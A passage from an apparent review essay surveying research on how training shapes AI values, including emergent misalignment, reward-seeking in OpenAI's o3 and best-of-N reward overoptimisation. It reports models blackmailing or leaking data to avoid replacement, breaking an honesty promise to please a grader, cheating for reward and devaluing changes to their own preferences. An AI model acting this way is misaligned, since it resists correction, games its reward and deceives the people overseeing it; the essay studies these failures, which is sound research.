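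The OpenAI experiment used one set of fictional scenarios, and its researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The lesson in those scenarios did not carry over to realistic tasks, but other kinds of document might work better.

### Teaching the reasons for the behaviour

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that tested more directly whether reading can determine which motive a model learns from the same behaviour. The researchers began with two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, and wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave and why. Both endorsed the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things.

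Each copy read many invented documents discussing one of the specifications. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences. The researchers next asked about subjects the cheese training had not covered. The copy that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy that had read about America gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Reading the documents without the cheese training had a weaker effect.

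The conversations about cheese were consistent with both values, just as painting the barn was consistent with many motives. The text the model had read beforehand determined which value it learned from them. This is good evidence that developers can use human concepts to influence how a lesson generalises, but weaker evidence about powerful AI, because a model gives up nothing by expressing a preference for cheap chairs.

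Li and colleagues then tried a harder test. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a specification explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on text about the specification and on ordinary conversations that followed it. One model's rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent, and the other's from 54 to 7. Training on the conversations alone, with written reasoning included, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent.

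Explaining the rules also made models less likely to twist them. Some models that had learned a list of safety rules without explanations reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions. One did this in 20 per cent of cases. This fell to 12 per cent when the researchers added more detailed rules, and to 2 per cent when they explained the values behind the existing rules.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that reasons mattered for Anthropic's own models too. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

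An even less obvious kind of example worked equally well with far less text. In these conversations, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant had no temptation to resist, but after training on them, the model did better when it faced one. It also did better on a broader set of tests than models trained on scenarios that closely resembled the original ones.

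The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they were not merely memorising it.

But the models did not fully treat the character they had read about as their own. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining and treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. A model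 can therefore have learned how a good assistant would act and still act differently, because it is playing another character.

### How narrow training can produce a bad character

Human concepts can also spread bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident after training a model to write insecure code. When asked about other things, the model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow training in bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more broadly.

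Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on subtly bad medical advice, as described in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. All the models they tested became broadly misaligned. The models gave sexist answers, declared AI superior to people and recommended unnecessary surgery for profit. The slides describe the result as a stereotype of evil, which is a very human idea.

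To find the cause inside the models, the researchers subtracted a model's average internal activity on good answers from its average on bad ones, which gave a direction in the space of possible internal states. Pushing an ordinary model's activity in this direction made it misbehave, and removing the direction from a misaligned model made it behave well again. Models trained on bad medical advice, insecure code and dangerous advice about extreme sports had very similar directions (above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), and removing one model's direction from another could make the other behave well too.

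A model trained to give bad medical advice can become bad in general, even though it could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues first tried to confine the damage to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects, but this didn't work. They succeeded only when they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for possible answers have moved from the original model's. Training then minimised the sum of this penalty and the error on the medical examples.

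A narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. The researchers found that the general solution is more efficient, meaning that it fits the training examples better for a given size of change to the model. It is also more stable, since small random disturbances worsen its fit less. It has a larger effect on the model's predictions about ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it uses a concept that was already important there. A model that already has a concept of a harmful adviser may only need to strengthen it to become generally harmful, whereas a narrowly harmful model must also learn when to suppress it. The researchers haven't tested whether these measures can predict how other training will generalise.

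Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the model's earlier learning matters. They found no strong case in which varying the training schedule let a model learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere. They could also partly predict how badly a model would answer each test question from its internal activity on that question before the harmful training.

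Marks and colleagues explain the effect by treating each training example as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Pretraining has taught the model to imitate many characters, and somebody who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely than most to be malicious. In another experiment they describe, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to say that the United States has 38 states, apparently because the training had made it more likely to play somebody from the nineteenth century.

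An invented example shows how quickly such evidence adds up. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would put a flaw in half its programs, and a well-meaning one would do so by mistake in 1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the probability of malice to about 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user had asked for the flaws, both kinds of assistant would have supplied them, and the probability would have stayed at 1 per cent.

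This also explains why a simple remedy called inoculation prompting works. When researchers change the user's request to explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. As in the cheese experiment, the context of a behaviour changes what the model learns from it.

Some of the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect very sensitive to minor features of the training data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. The study also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, which is a reason to be cautious about the shared direction that Soligo and colleagues reported.

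Low rates of misalignment are particularly hard to interpret because harmless training data can produce them too. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that models trained on unusual but harmless preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time when the preferences were about aesthetics and 4.5 per cent when they were about excrement. An earlier study had found a rate of about 4 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one and measures loss of ability separately. It calls the reason for such broad generalisation an open question.

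To the extent that the effect is real, it supports Carlsmith's expectation that human concepts will shape a model's motives. The models could have learned almost anything that fitted the examples of bad medical advice, and they learned something people recognise as villainy. The effect is also a problem for optimists, because villainy is as available in human writing as virtue. Nobody told these models to want power, and developers who train a model on flawed examples could likewise give it a bad character without intending to. Tice and colleagues found that training a model beforehand on their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

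Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this. The recognisable villain that a model plays in chat may be only one part of a more complicated set of motives, and its behaviour in chat is weak evidence of what it would do with far greater power. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that human concepts only slightly influence what current models learn from training.

### How long the influence of pretraining lasts

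Human concepts might have less influence as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short announcement of the work by Marks and colleagues, says that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that AIs with more post-training may be less like the characters they learned in pretraining. *The behavioral selection model* similarly predicts that the harder training optimises a model's behaviour, the more its motives will depend on what earns reward.

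The experiments disagree about how soon this happens. In OpenAI's realistic tests, further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning and that the model kept improving. But their training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded success in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The documents and models also differed, so neither result refutes the other. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating.

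Li and colleagues found that training a model on the specification first made later training much more efficient, but with enough examples of good reasoning, one of their models did about as well without that step. By then, both versions had almost stopped misbehaving on the test, so it would take a harder test to show whether the two versions' motives still differed.

None of these experiments tests what happens when an AI thinks about its own motives and revises them. *The behavioral selection model* leaves this out too, and its author later regretted not making that clearer. People sometimes give up a desire after deciding that it conflicts with something they care about more, and an AI might do the same with a value that training gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even if a young AI cared about people a little, most of that care would not survive once the AI began to reflect and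 modify itself. Carlsmith hopes that developers can test more capable AIs, and keep training them, before giving them any opportunity to act dangerously. This would let developers catch some changes of motive, if the AI doesn't hide them.

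## What weight models give to the values they represent

Training can give a model a motive to be honest that is too weak to affect its behavior. To check whether this happens, researchers have to estimate how much weight models give each value, mostly by studying the choices models make.

### Inferring a weight from choices

A single choice puts only a rough limit on a weight. If the holiday planner picks the beach over the tour, its weight on novelty must be below 2/9, but it could be 0.1 or zero. To find out which, you could offer it two equally pleasant trips, one more novel than the other. A planner with a weight of 0.1 will always take the more novel one, while a planner with a weight of zero will have no preference. The difference matters because, under a goal with diminishing returns, a low weight does much less damage than a weight of zero.

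Language models may also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers ask many questions and fit a scale to the answers. A common method gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and some random variation around it, with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. A program searches for the utilities that best fit all the answers. If even the best ones fit badly, the model's choices don't follow a single ranking.

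Researchers can easily ask thousands of these forced-choice questions, but a model gives up nothing by answering them. Long written answers better show which values a model brings up unprompted. Behaviour in long tasks is closest to what people worry about, because the model may have to leave a job unfinished to act on a value. However, each task usually tests only one or two trade-offs.

Any of these methods can produce a number even if the system has no single set of weights. If a model plays a strict accountant in one conversation and a generous friend in another, its average weight on thrift may describe neither character.

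### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted utilities to the answers.

A single scale fitted the larger models' preferences better than the smaller models'. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

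The researchers then varied the quantity *N* of a good, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each good. They used these curves to calculate the model's exchange rates between goods. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the rate appeared to be roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

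A tenfold exchange rate between lives in two countries doesn't imply a tenfold difference in the weight a model gives them. Suppose the curves for American and Japanese lives have the same *a* but different values of *b*. One Japanese life is worth ten American lives if *b* is higher for Japan by *a* × ln 10, or about 2.3*a*. But an extra life in either country adds about *a*/*N*, which doesn't depend on *b*. An AI that maximised the sum of these two utilities would therefore divide a budget equally between the countries if lives cost the same to save in each. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is impartial, because the real curves may differ in *a* too, and adding the utilities is an assumption.

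The logarithmic curve also implies that going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from a million lives to two million, which few people would accept as a policy for saving lives. The curve may better describe how the model compares numbers in a questionnaire than how much weight it gives to people's lives.

Another difficulty is that the questions present each option as an observation and ask which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, so the model might respond to what the observation suggests about everything else. Asking each question in both orders helps with a different problem, a bias towards one position, but it can make that bias look like indifference, because a model that always picks the first option will pick each outcome exactly half the time.

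However, the utilities are probably not just a product of the fitting. The researchers trained probes to predict them from the models' internal states, and in larger models the probes' predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

### Whether a model has one set of weights

A person who rates power highly usually rates caring for others lower. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' values are related in the same way. They gave six models, including GPT-4, a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten. Each model answered it 300 times with each of five prompts. The researchers compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

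With a plain prompt, the relations between the models' values did not resemble those found in people. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for those close to it 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first. When told to answer as a person with one particular value, such as protecting nature, the models also gave high ratings to that value's neighbours on Schwartz's circle and lower ratings to more distant values. The mismatch with the human circle, measured by squared distances, fell from 0.42–0.92 to 0.10–0.23.

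The plain-prompt result is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems. Correlations measure how answers vary together, and the models' answers hardly varied between runs. But the models also gave inconsistent ratings to items that measured the same value, which is harder to dismiss. The models could represent how human values fit together, and use this to play a coherent person, without showing the same pattern when they weren't given a person to play.

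Small models can be unstable in more basic ways. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four models each question ten times. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item, while Mistral-7B never did. This is a harsh test, since a model that gave its usual answer 95 per cent of the time would still change at least once on 40 per cent of the questions. Mistral's perfect score was also misleading, because it kept only about 21 per cent of its answers after minor changes to the questions, compared with the 17 per cent expected from random guessing.

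The models were more consistent when they chose between two actions, although Llama-3-8B tended to pick whichever came second. When the order of the options changed, it chose the same action only 45 per cent of the time. In a study that used only one order, this habit could have looked like a moral preference.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared models' short answers with their long ones. They gave small models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it expresses honesty and courage, while keeping it secret expresses privacy and independence. The researchers used the models' choices to rank 301 values. They then asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the most important, and ranked the values again by how early they appeared.

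The two rankings correlated only weakly, and asking for a different number of arguments changed the ranking too. Models with post-training were only modestly more consistent than those without it. They were also more consistent about everyday dilemmas than about public controversies such as crime and technology.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the measurements. If only half of the variation in each ranking reflected real preferences, two rankings of identical preferences would correlate at about 0.5. One model, OLMo-7B, gave quite different rankings even when the researchers repeated the same request for a long answer. The rankings also measure slightly different things, as a model might list an argument first because it is easy to explain. The study therefore doesn't prove that these models have different values in short and long answers, but it is a good reason not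 to use a multiple-choice test to predict which values will dominate a long report.

### Asking a model to change its weights

A user can also try to change how much weight a model gives a value by asking it to. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models to value or reject each of 32 values, either slightly or strongly, while answering 500 prompts. To measure the effect, the researchers had another model rank each answer among texts that expressed the value to a known degree. They preferred rankings because direct scores from different models often conflicted on whether a text supported or opposed a value.

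When told to reject benevolence strongly, Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet still expressed about as much of it as before, while Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 expressed much less. Among the other values, conformity hardly changed in either direction, and hedonism was easier to strengthen than to weaken. Security mostly decreased, because the models already expressed so much of it that there was little room for more.

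When Kim and colleagues set targets for five values at once, the value with the strongest target dominated the answer. A strong request for universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature, could even reduce conformity when the same prompt asked for slightly more conformity.

Benevolence that a user can't easily switch off supports the optimistic view. But the interference between values suggests that an operator could cause an omission by accident. For example, a company might tell its AI agent to care strongly about efficiency, and so reduce its concern for things the company never thought to mention. The experiment measured only the values expressed in answers, though, and a model that plays a selfish character on request might still behave considerately when doing real work.

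### From professed values to action

Researchers know much less about whether models act on the values they profess. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is limited evidence about behaviour, because it compares two kinds of answer and the choices were hypothetical. Tests of behaviour can be unreliable too, because models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests, as OpenAI notes.

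In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whose wishes count most when a model works on a task. The candidates included users, the developer and the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning). They did not simply state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a model might recognise the test and choose whatever would make it look good.

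Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader prefers, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' do. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, each to please a known party, and the method identified the right party each time.

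They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The balance among the other parties changed comparatively little.

One test involved a promise to be honest, not just a coding style. The model had made this promise to a supervisor and had to break it to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke it.

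| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leaders prefer finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward. It broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it read any documents, which fits the idea that it already expected to be rewarded for finishing tasks.

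In a simple model of the table, the log odds of breaking the promise are *c* + *g* − *d* in the first column and *c* − *g* + *d* in the second, where *g* is the weight of the grader's wishes, *d* is the weight of the leaders' wishes, and *c* is everything else that affects the choice. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2(*g* − *d*), so *g* − *d* is about 0.4 for the early version and 2.1 for the late one, roughly a fivefold increase. But the experiment measures only the difference between the two weights. The leaders' wishes might have had no weight, or considerable weight that the grader's wishes exceeded. A test in which the grader had no preference would help to separate these possibilities.

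A model that reasons about what its grader rewards and acts accordingly is "reward-seeking". Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, getting a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. For example, a model might decide not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its good behaviour depends on the grader.

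The two are connected, however. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of an open model that had learned to cheat for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find this effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so the difference in results could come from the training, the model or the replication itself. The o3 result comes from unfinished versions and mostly from coding tasks, so it doesn't establish how the released model weighs its users' wishes.

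### How training can drive a weight towards zero

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to explain why training strengthens some traits and weakens others. The equation relates a trait's spread to how strongly it correlates with reproductive success, and in training, reward takes the place of reproduction. In the paper's small simulation, a trait the reward ignored still became more common if it tended to accompany rewarded actions, and less common if it accompanied unrewarded ones. Training couldn't change a trait that no action displayed. So a value that a model represents but never acts on can't gain weight this way.

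This kind of reasoning also predicts what happens when real models are trained. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation based on how common a behaviour is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, both measured before reinforcement learning. After the developers fitted one constant to a single run, predicted and actual gains in reward correlated at 0.79 across 318 runs. The method also predicted whether training would amplify or suppress particular kinds of misbehaviour.

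In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework they use to measure such pressures. They want to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. Variety in training may be one of these pressures. A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

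Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies the odds of whatever strategy earned the reward by 1.01. A model can succeed through a habit that works in only one environment, or by working out what the grader wants, which works in every environment but starts out 10,000 times rarer. With one environment, both strategies grow by the same factor, so the habit stays 10,000 times more common. If the steps are split evenly among 100 environments, each habit is reinforced in only 10 steps and grows by about 10 per cent. Working out what the grader wants is reinforced in all 1,000 steps and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends up nearly twice as common as the habit in each environment.

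This is a problem for optimists, because variety is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. More varied examples would help to distinguish honesty from a narrow habit that resembles it, but not from a desire to satisfy the grader if the grader always rewarded honesty.

Training can also reduce a weight because the scorer rarely rewards the value. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies of an AI that must choose between completing a task and serving another aim, such as sparing someone's feelings. People reward the task with probability *p*, and the copies complete it with probability *f*. All the copies face the same situation, so if they all make the choice that people don't reward, none survive. In the simplest case, the population's long-run growth depends on

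*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = *p*. If people reward kindness over the task a tenth of the time, selection favours copies that choose kindness a tenth of the time. An automated scorer that rewards the task every time makes *p* equal to 1, and kindness disappears.

Training that maximises average reward distorts the weights even more. The average is *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), so if *p* is just above one half, or higher, the best policy is to complete the task every time. A model that could tell which situations called for kindness would earn more reward, but only if the scorer rewarded it for being kind in them. The weights most at risk are therefore those on things scorers seldom check, such as whether a working program will be unpleasant for someone else to maintain.

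### Small errors, near-zero weights and inconsistency

I don't think the measured shifts can all be small errors of the kind Grace has in mind. One version of o3 breaks a promise 87 per cent of the time in one condition and 9 per cent in the other, which is too large a difference to explain by its weighing the grader's wishes 10 per cent too heavily. But the experiments don't establish that any human value has a weight of zero. Because they mostly set values against strong competitors, they can show which value prevails but give little evidence of whether the other has any weight.

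Developers can also improve how a model weighs values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were based on profiles from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios that the training didn't cover. But they found that the utilities fitted to larger models assigned lower value to having the models' preferences changed later, although they saw no sign that the models actively resisted such changes.

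Some people who worry about future AI think current models have quite good values overall. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) compares what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after long reflection, calls the choice between them close, and would probably pick Claude. If that is right, the model's errors are within the range of human disagreement, which is the standard Grace proposed. The comparison is an informed impression, not a measurement, and evhub remains very worried about later systems.

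Inconsistent weights can protect people from a slightly wrong goal. In the budget example, the AI with the linear goal spent all 100 units on one attribute because that attribute's weight was always 0.01 higher than the next. Suppose the weights instead varied so much that each attribute had the highest weight in a quarter of the decisions, and the AI spent one unit at a time. It would spend about 25 units on each attribute, which is the best possible result.

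This protection is weak for attributes that rarely come top. One that came top in only 1 per cent of decisions would get about 1 unit, as if its weight were 0.01, and one that never came top would get nothing. Variation also helps only when a system makes many small decisions, because an AI that made one irreversible decision would use whatever weights it had at the time. A person who knew how the weights depended on wording could also choose wording that produced the weights they wanted.

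People can't count on models' answers remaining inconsistent. Du, Sun and colleagues found unstable answers in small models, while Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences were more coherent and more alike. If developers use several capable models to check each other's decisions, the models may all undervalue the same things.

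## Whether a learned concept survives being maximised

An AI could give every value the right weight and still do harm if its concepts of those values were slightly wrong. These errors might hardly matter in ordinary cases but matter a lot if the AI searches for whatever fits a concept best.

### Typical faces and maximally face-like ones

There are two ways to get a face from a learned concept of faces. Sampling produces typical examples, with common kinds of face appearing more often than rare ones. Maximising scores images by how face-like they are and searches for the one with the highest score.

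The website in Grace's argument about faces and noses makes its faces by sampling from a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into images. The website's developers trained the generator against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs.

Soares answered Grace's argument by asking people to wake him when the supposedly most face-like image looks human. Readers disagreed about which image he meant. One suggested the generator's most probable face, which looks normal and can be produced by setting all the generator's random numbers to zero. Others thought he meant the image that a discriminator or similar scorer would rate highest. Google's DeepDream searched for images in roughly this way, and its pictures are notoriously nightmarish.

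A defender of Grace's argument objected that people don't generate faces by maximising a score. A critic agreed, but thought this made face generators a poor comparison for an AI that pursues a goal. If you want an excellent essay, the one a language model rates most probable is no use. It may be a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated. You want the essay that scores highest for quality, so you need a scorer that still works on essays unlike any it has seen. An AI that chooses between plans also needs a scorer that works on unfamiliar plans.

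Another reader, who defended Grace's narrower point about missing features, doubted that a safe AI would need a scorer able to withstand unlimited search.

A mistake in an AI's goals could also do more harm than a mistake in a generated face. In a recorded conversation about Grace's essay, one speaker guessed that one or two in a million of the website's faces would look very unrealistic. That rate is excellent for a portrait program, whose developers can discard the bad faces and retrain it, but a low average error rate doesn't limit the damage if a single error can be catastrophic. The other speaker added that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, whereas a plan can look good to everyone who checks it and still turn out badly.

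### Staying close to typical examples

The defender of Grace's argument proposed that an AI could plan the way newer image programs draw. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic image remains, and a scorer can steer each step towards a particular kind of image. A planner could similarly combine a model of realistic futures with a scorer that steers towards good ones. Its plans would have to be plausible as well as high-scoring, so it would seldom produce the strange cases where the scorer fails.

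A simple formula describes this compromise. The planner chooses option *x* with a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*x*) × e^(*λs*(*x*)),

where *p*₀(*x*) is how probable the option was to begin with, *s*(*x*) is its score and *λ* is the optimisation pressure. When *λ* is 1, an option that starts out a thousand times rarer than another needs a score 6.9 points higher to become equally likely, since ln 1,000 is about 6.9. When *λ* is 100, it needs only 0.069 points more. The defender acknowledged that turning up the scorer in planners of this kind gives plans that score higher but are less realistic.

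The compromise holds back every rare option equally, whether it exploits a mistake or is better than anything people have tried. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce a good face, however hard a scorer steered it. Many good futures would also look strange to people today. A planner that stayed close to what people usually do might never find a cure for a disease that nobody has cured.

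The defender replied that a planner could retrain on its own plans and gradually learn to do new things. But each round of retraining changes what the planner treats as typical, and the protection weakens unless the scorer improves too. The defender thought it natural to improve both together. The critic doubted that this would work even with many perfectly diligent human judges, because an AI asked to do something very difficult may find it easier to build something that only looks like success.

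Another alignment researcher blamed the design in which an AI looks for the plan that a grader will mark highest. Such an AI has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and the researcher doubts that anyone can build a grader that no plan can fool. An AI with values of its own might not work this way. The researcher imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one holiday house. If he knows this about himself, his kindness gives him a reason to stay away. An AI that cared about people might likewise avoid situations in which its care would fail.

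Critics answered that a capable AI must select very strongly among possible plans, however it works internally, and that someone still has to explain why this selection would favour good outcomes. The example also depends on the man knowing where his kindness fails. An AI with a wrong concept of kindness might see nothing wrong with plans that exploit the mistake.

Developers could also stop training before an AI's desires fit its reward too closely. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a future AI that keeps adjusting its desires to match a reward function. The longer it does this, the better its desires fit the reward, including the reward's mistakes. If the reward includes human feedback, for example, the AI might learn to kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. Stopping early avoids some of this, but the AI must then extend concepts it learned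 from ordinary cases to situations where nobody has corrected it.

The post suggests that human compassion partly avoids the dilemma. People learn what suffering is from those around them, and they don't unlearn it when nobody is there. Most people would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens for a cup of bubble tea, even if no one would find out. An AI might similarly update some desires only in situations where the reward is trustworthy. But its designers would have to identify those situations, and the post offers no general solution.

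### How a wrong boundary acts like an omission

Suppose a scorer rewards smiling people but can't distinguish a living person from a good wax figure. It may still be right about 99.99 per cent of photographs, because few of them show wax figures. But it gives the same score to two outcomes that differ only in whether anybody is alive. Being alive is therefore an omitted attribute for any system that maximises the score, even though nobody left it off a list of values. If making wax figures takes fewer resources than keeping people alive and happy, the system will make wax figures, for the same reason that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot drove every omitted attribute to its minimum. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as optimisation pushing a model into the scorer's "null space", meaning the differences between outputs that don't change the score.

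A scorer can also reward something that people don't care about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a case where true quality depends on only a few features of an answer. The learned scorer scores those features correctly but may be wrong by any amount about the rest. If typical answers hardly vary in the other features, training on them has little chance of correcting the mistake. A search for high scores can then find answers in which those features are extreme.

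*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a scorer can be useful for typical answers but wrong about the best one. Three answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 of an irrelevant feature. The scorer adds 60 per cent of the quality to 40 per cent of the irrelevant feature, giving scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It puts the two better answers in the right order relative to each other, but gives the worst answer the highest score.

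Suppose a model gives the worst answer once in 100 attempts and splits the other attempts evenly among the remaining answers. A common method called best-of-*N* draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows what happens as *N* grows.

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.58 |
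| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.40 |

Every row uses the same scorer. Drawing a few answers helps because the model usually finds the best answer and discards the mediocre one. When many are drawn, the rare bad answer almost certainly turns up, and the scorer always ranks it highest.

### Learned scorers under rising pressure

In the best-known measurements of this effect, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised models increasingly hard against a reward model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that the reward model's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. The gap between the two grew predictably. But the "true" score came from a second, fixed reward model that stood in for people, so the experiment directly measured how one learned scorer departs from another.

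More training data helps surprisingly slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 human-style comparisons, then used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest true improvement each scorer achieved, at any number of answers, grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a formula in which improvement was proportional to the number of comparisons.

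Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, produces a gain that would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to achieve again, if the formula continued to hold. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and implies 150 million. The data don't clearly favour either formula, but under both, collecting enough comparisons to protect a scorer against a much harder search would be expensive.

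True quality can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall before it rises, instead of peaking and then falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) credits Khalaf and colleagues with identifying these patterns in 2025. A scorer that adds the same constant to every true score, for example, is inaccurate but ranks everything correctly, so maximising it does no harm.

The result of maximising a learned score depends largely on how the scorer's biggest errors compare with real differences in quality. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve. The best of 1,000 options, as chosen by a perfect scorer, will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in quality. A scorer with these errors will choose one about 2.3 above average, and searching harder continues to help. But if a few errors are far larger than any real difference in quality,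 the top-scoring options will mostly be those with huge errors. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites work by Kwa and colleagues (2024) on such "heavy-tailed" errors, which can make optimisation catastrophic.

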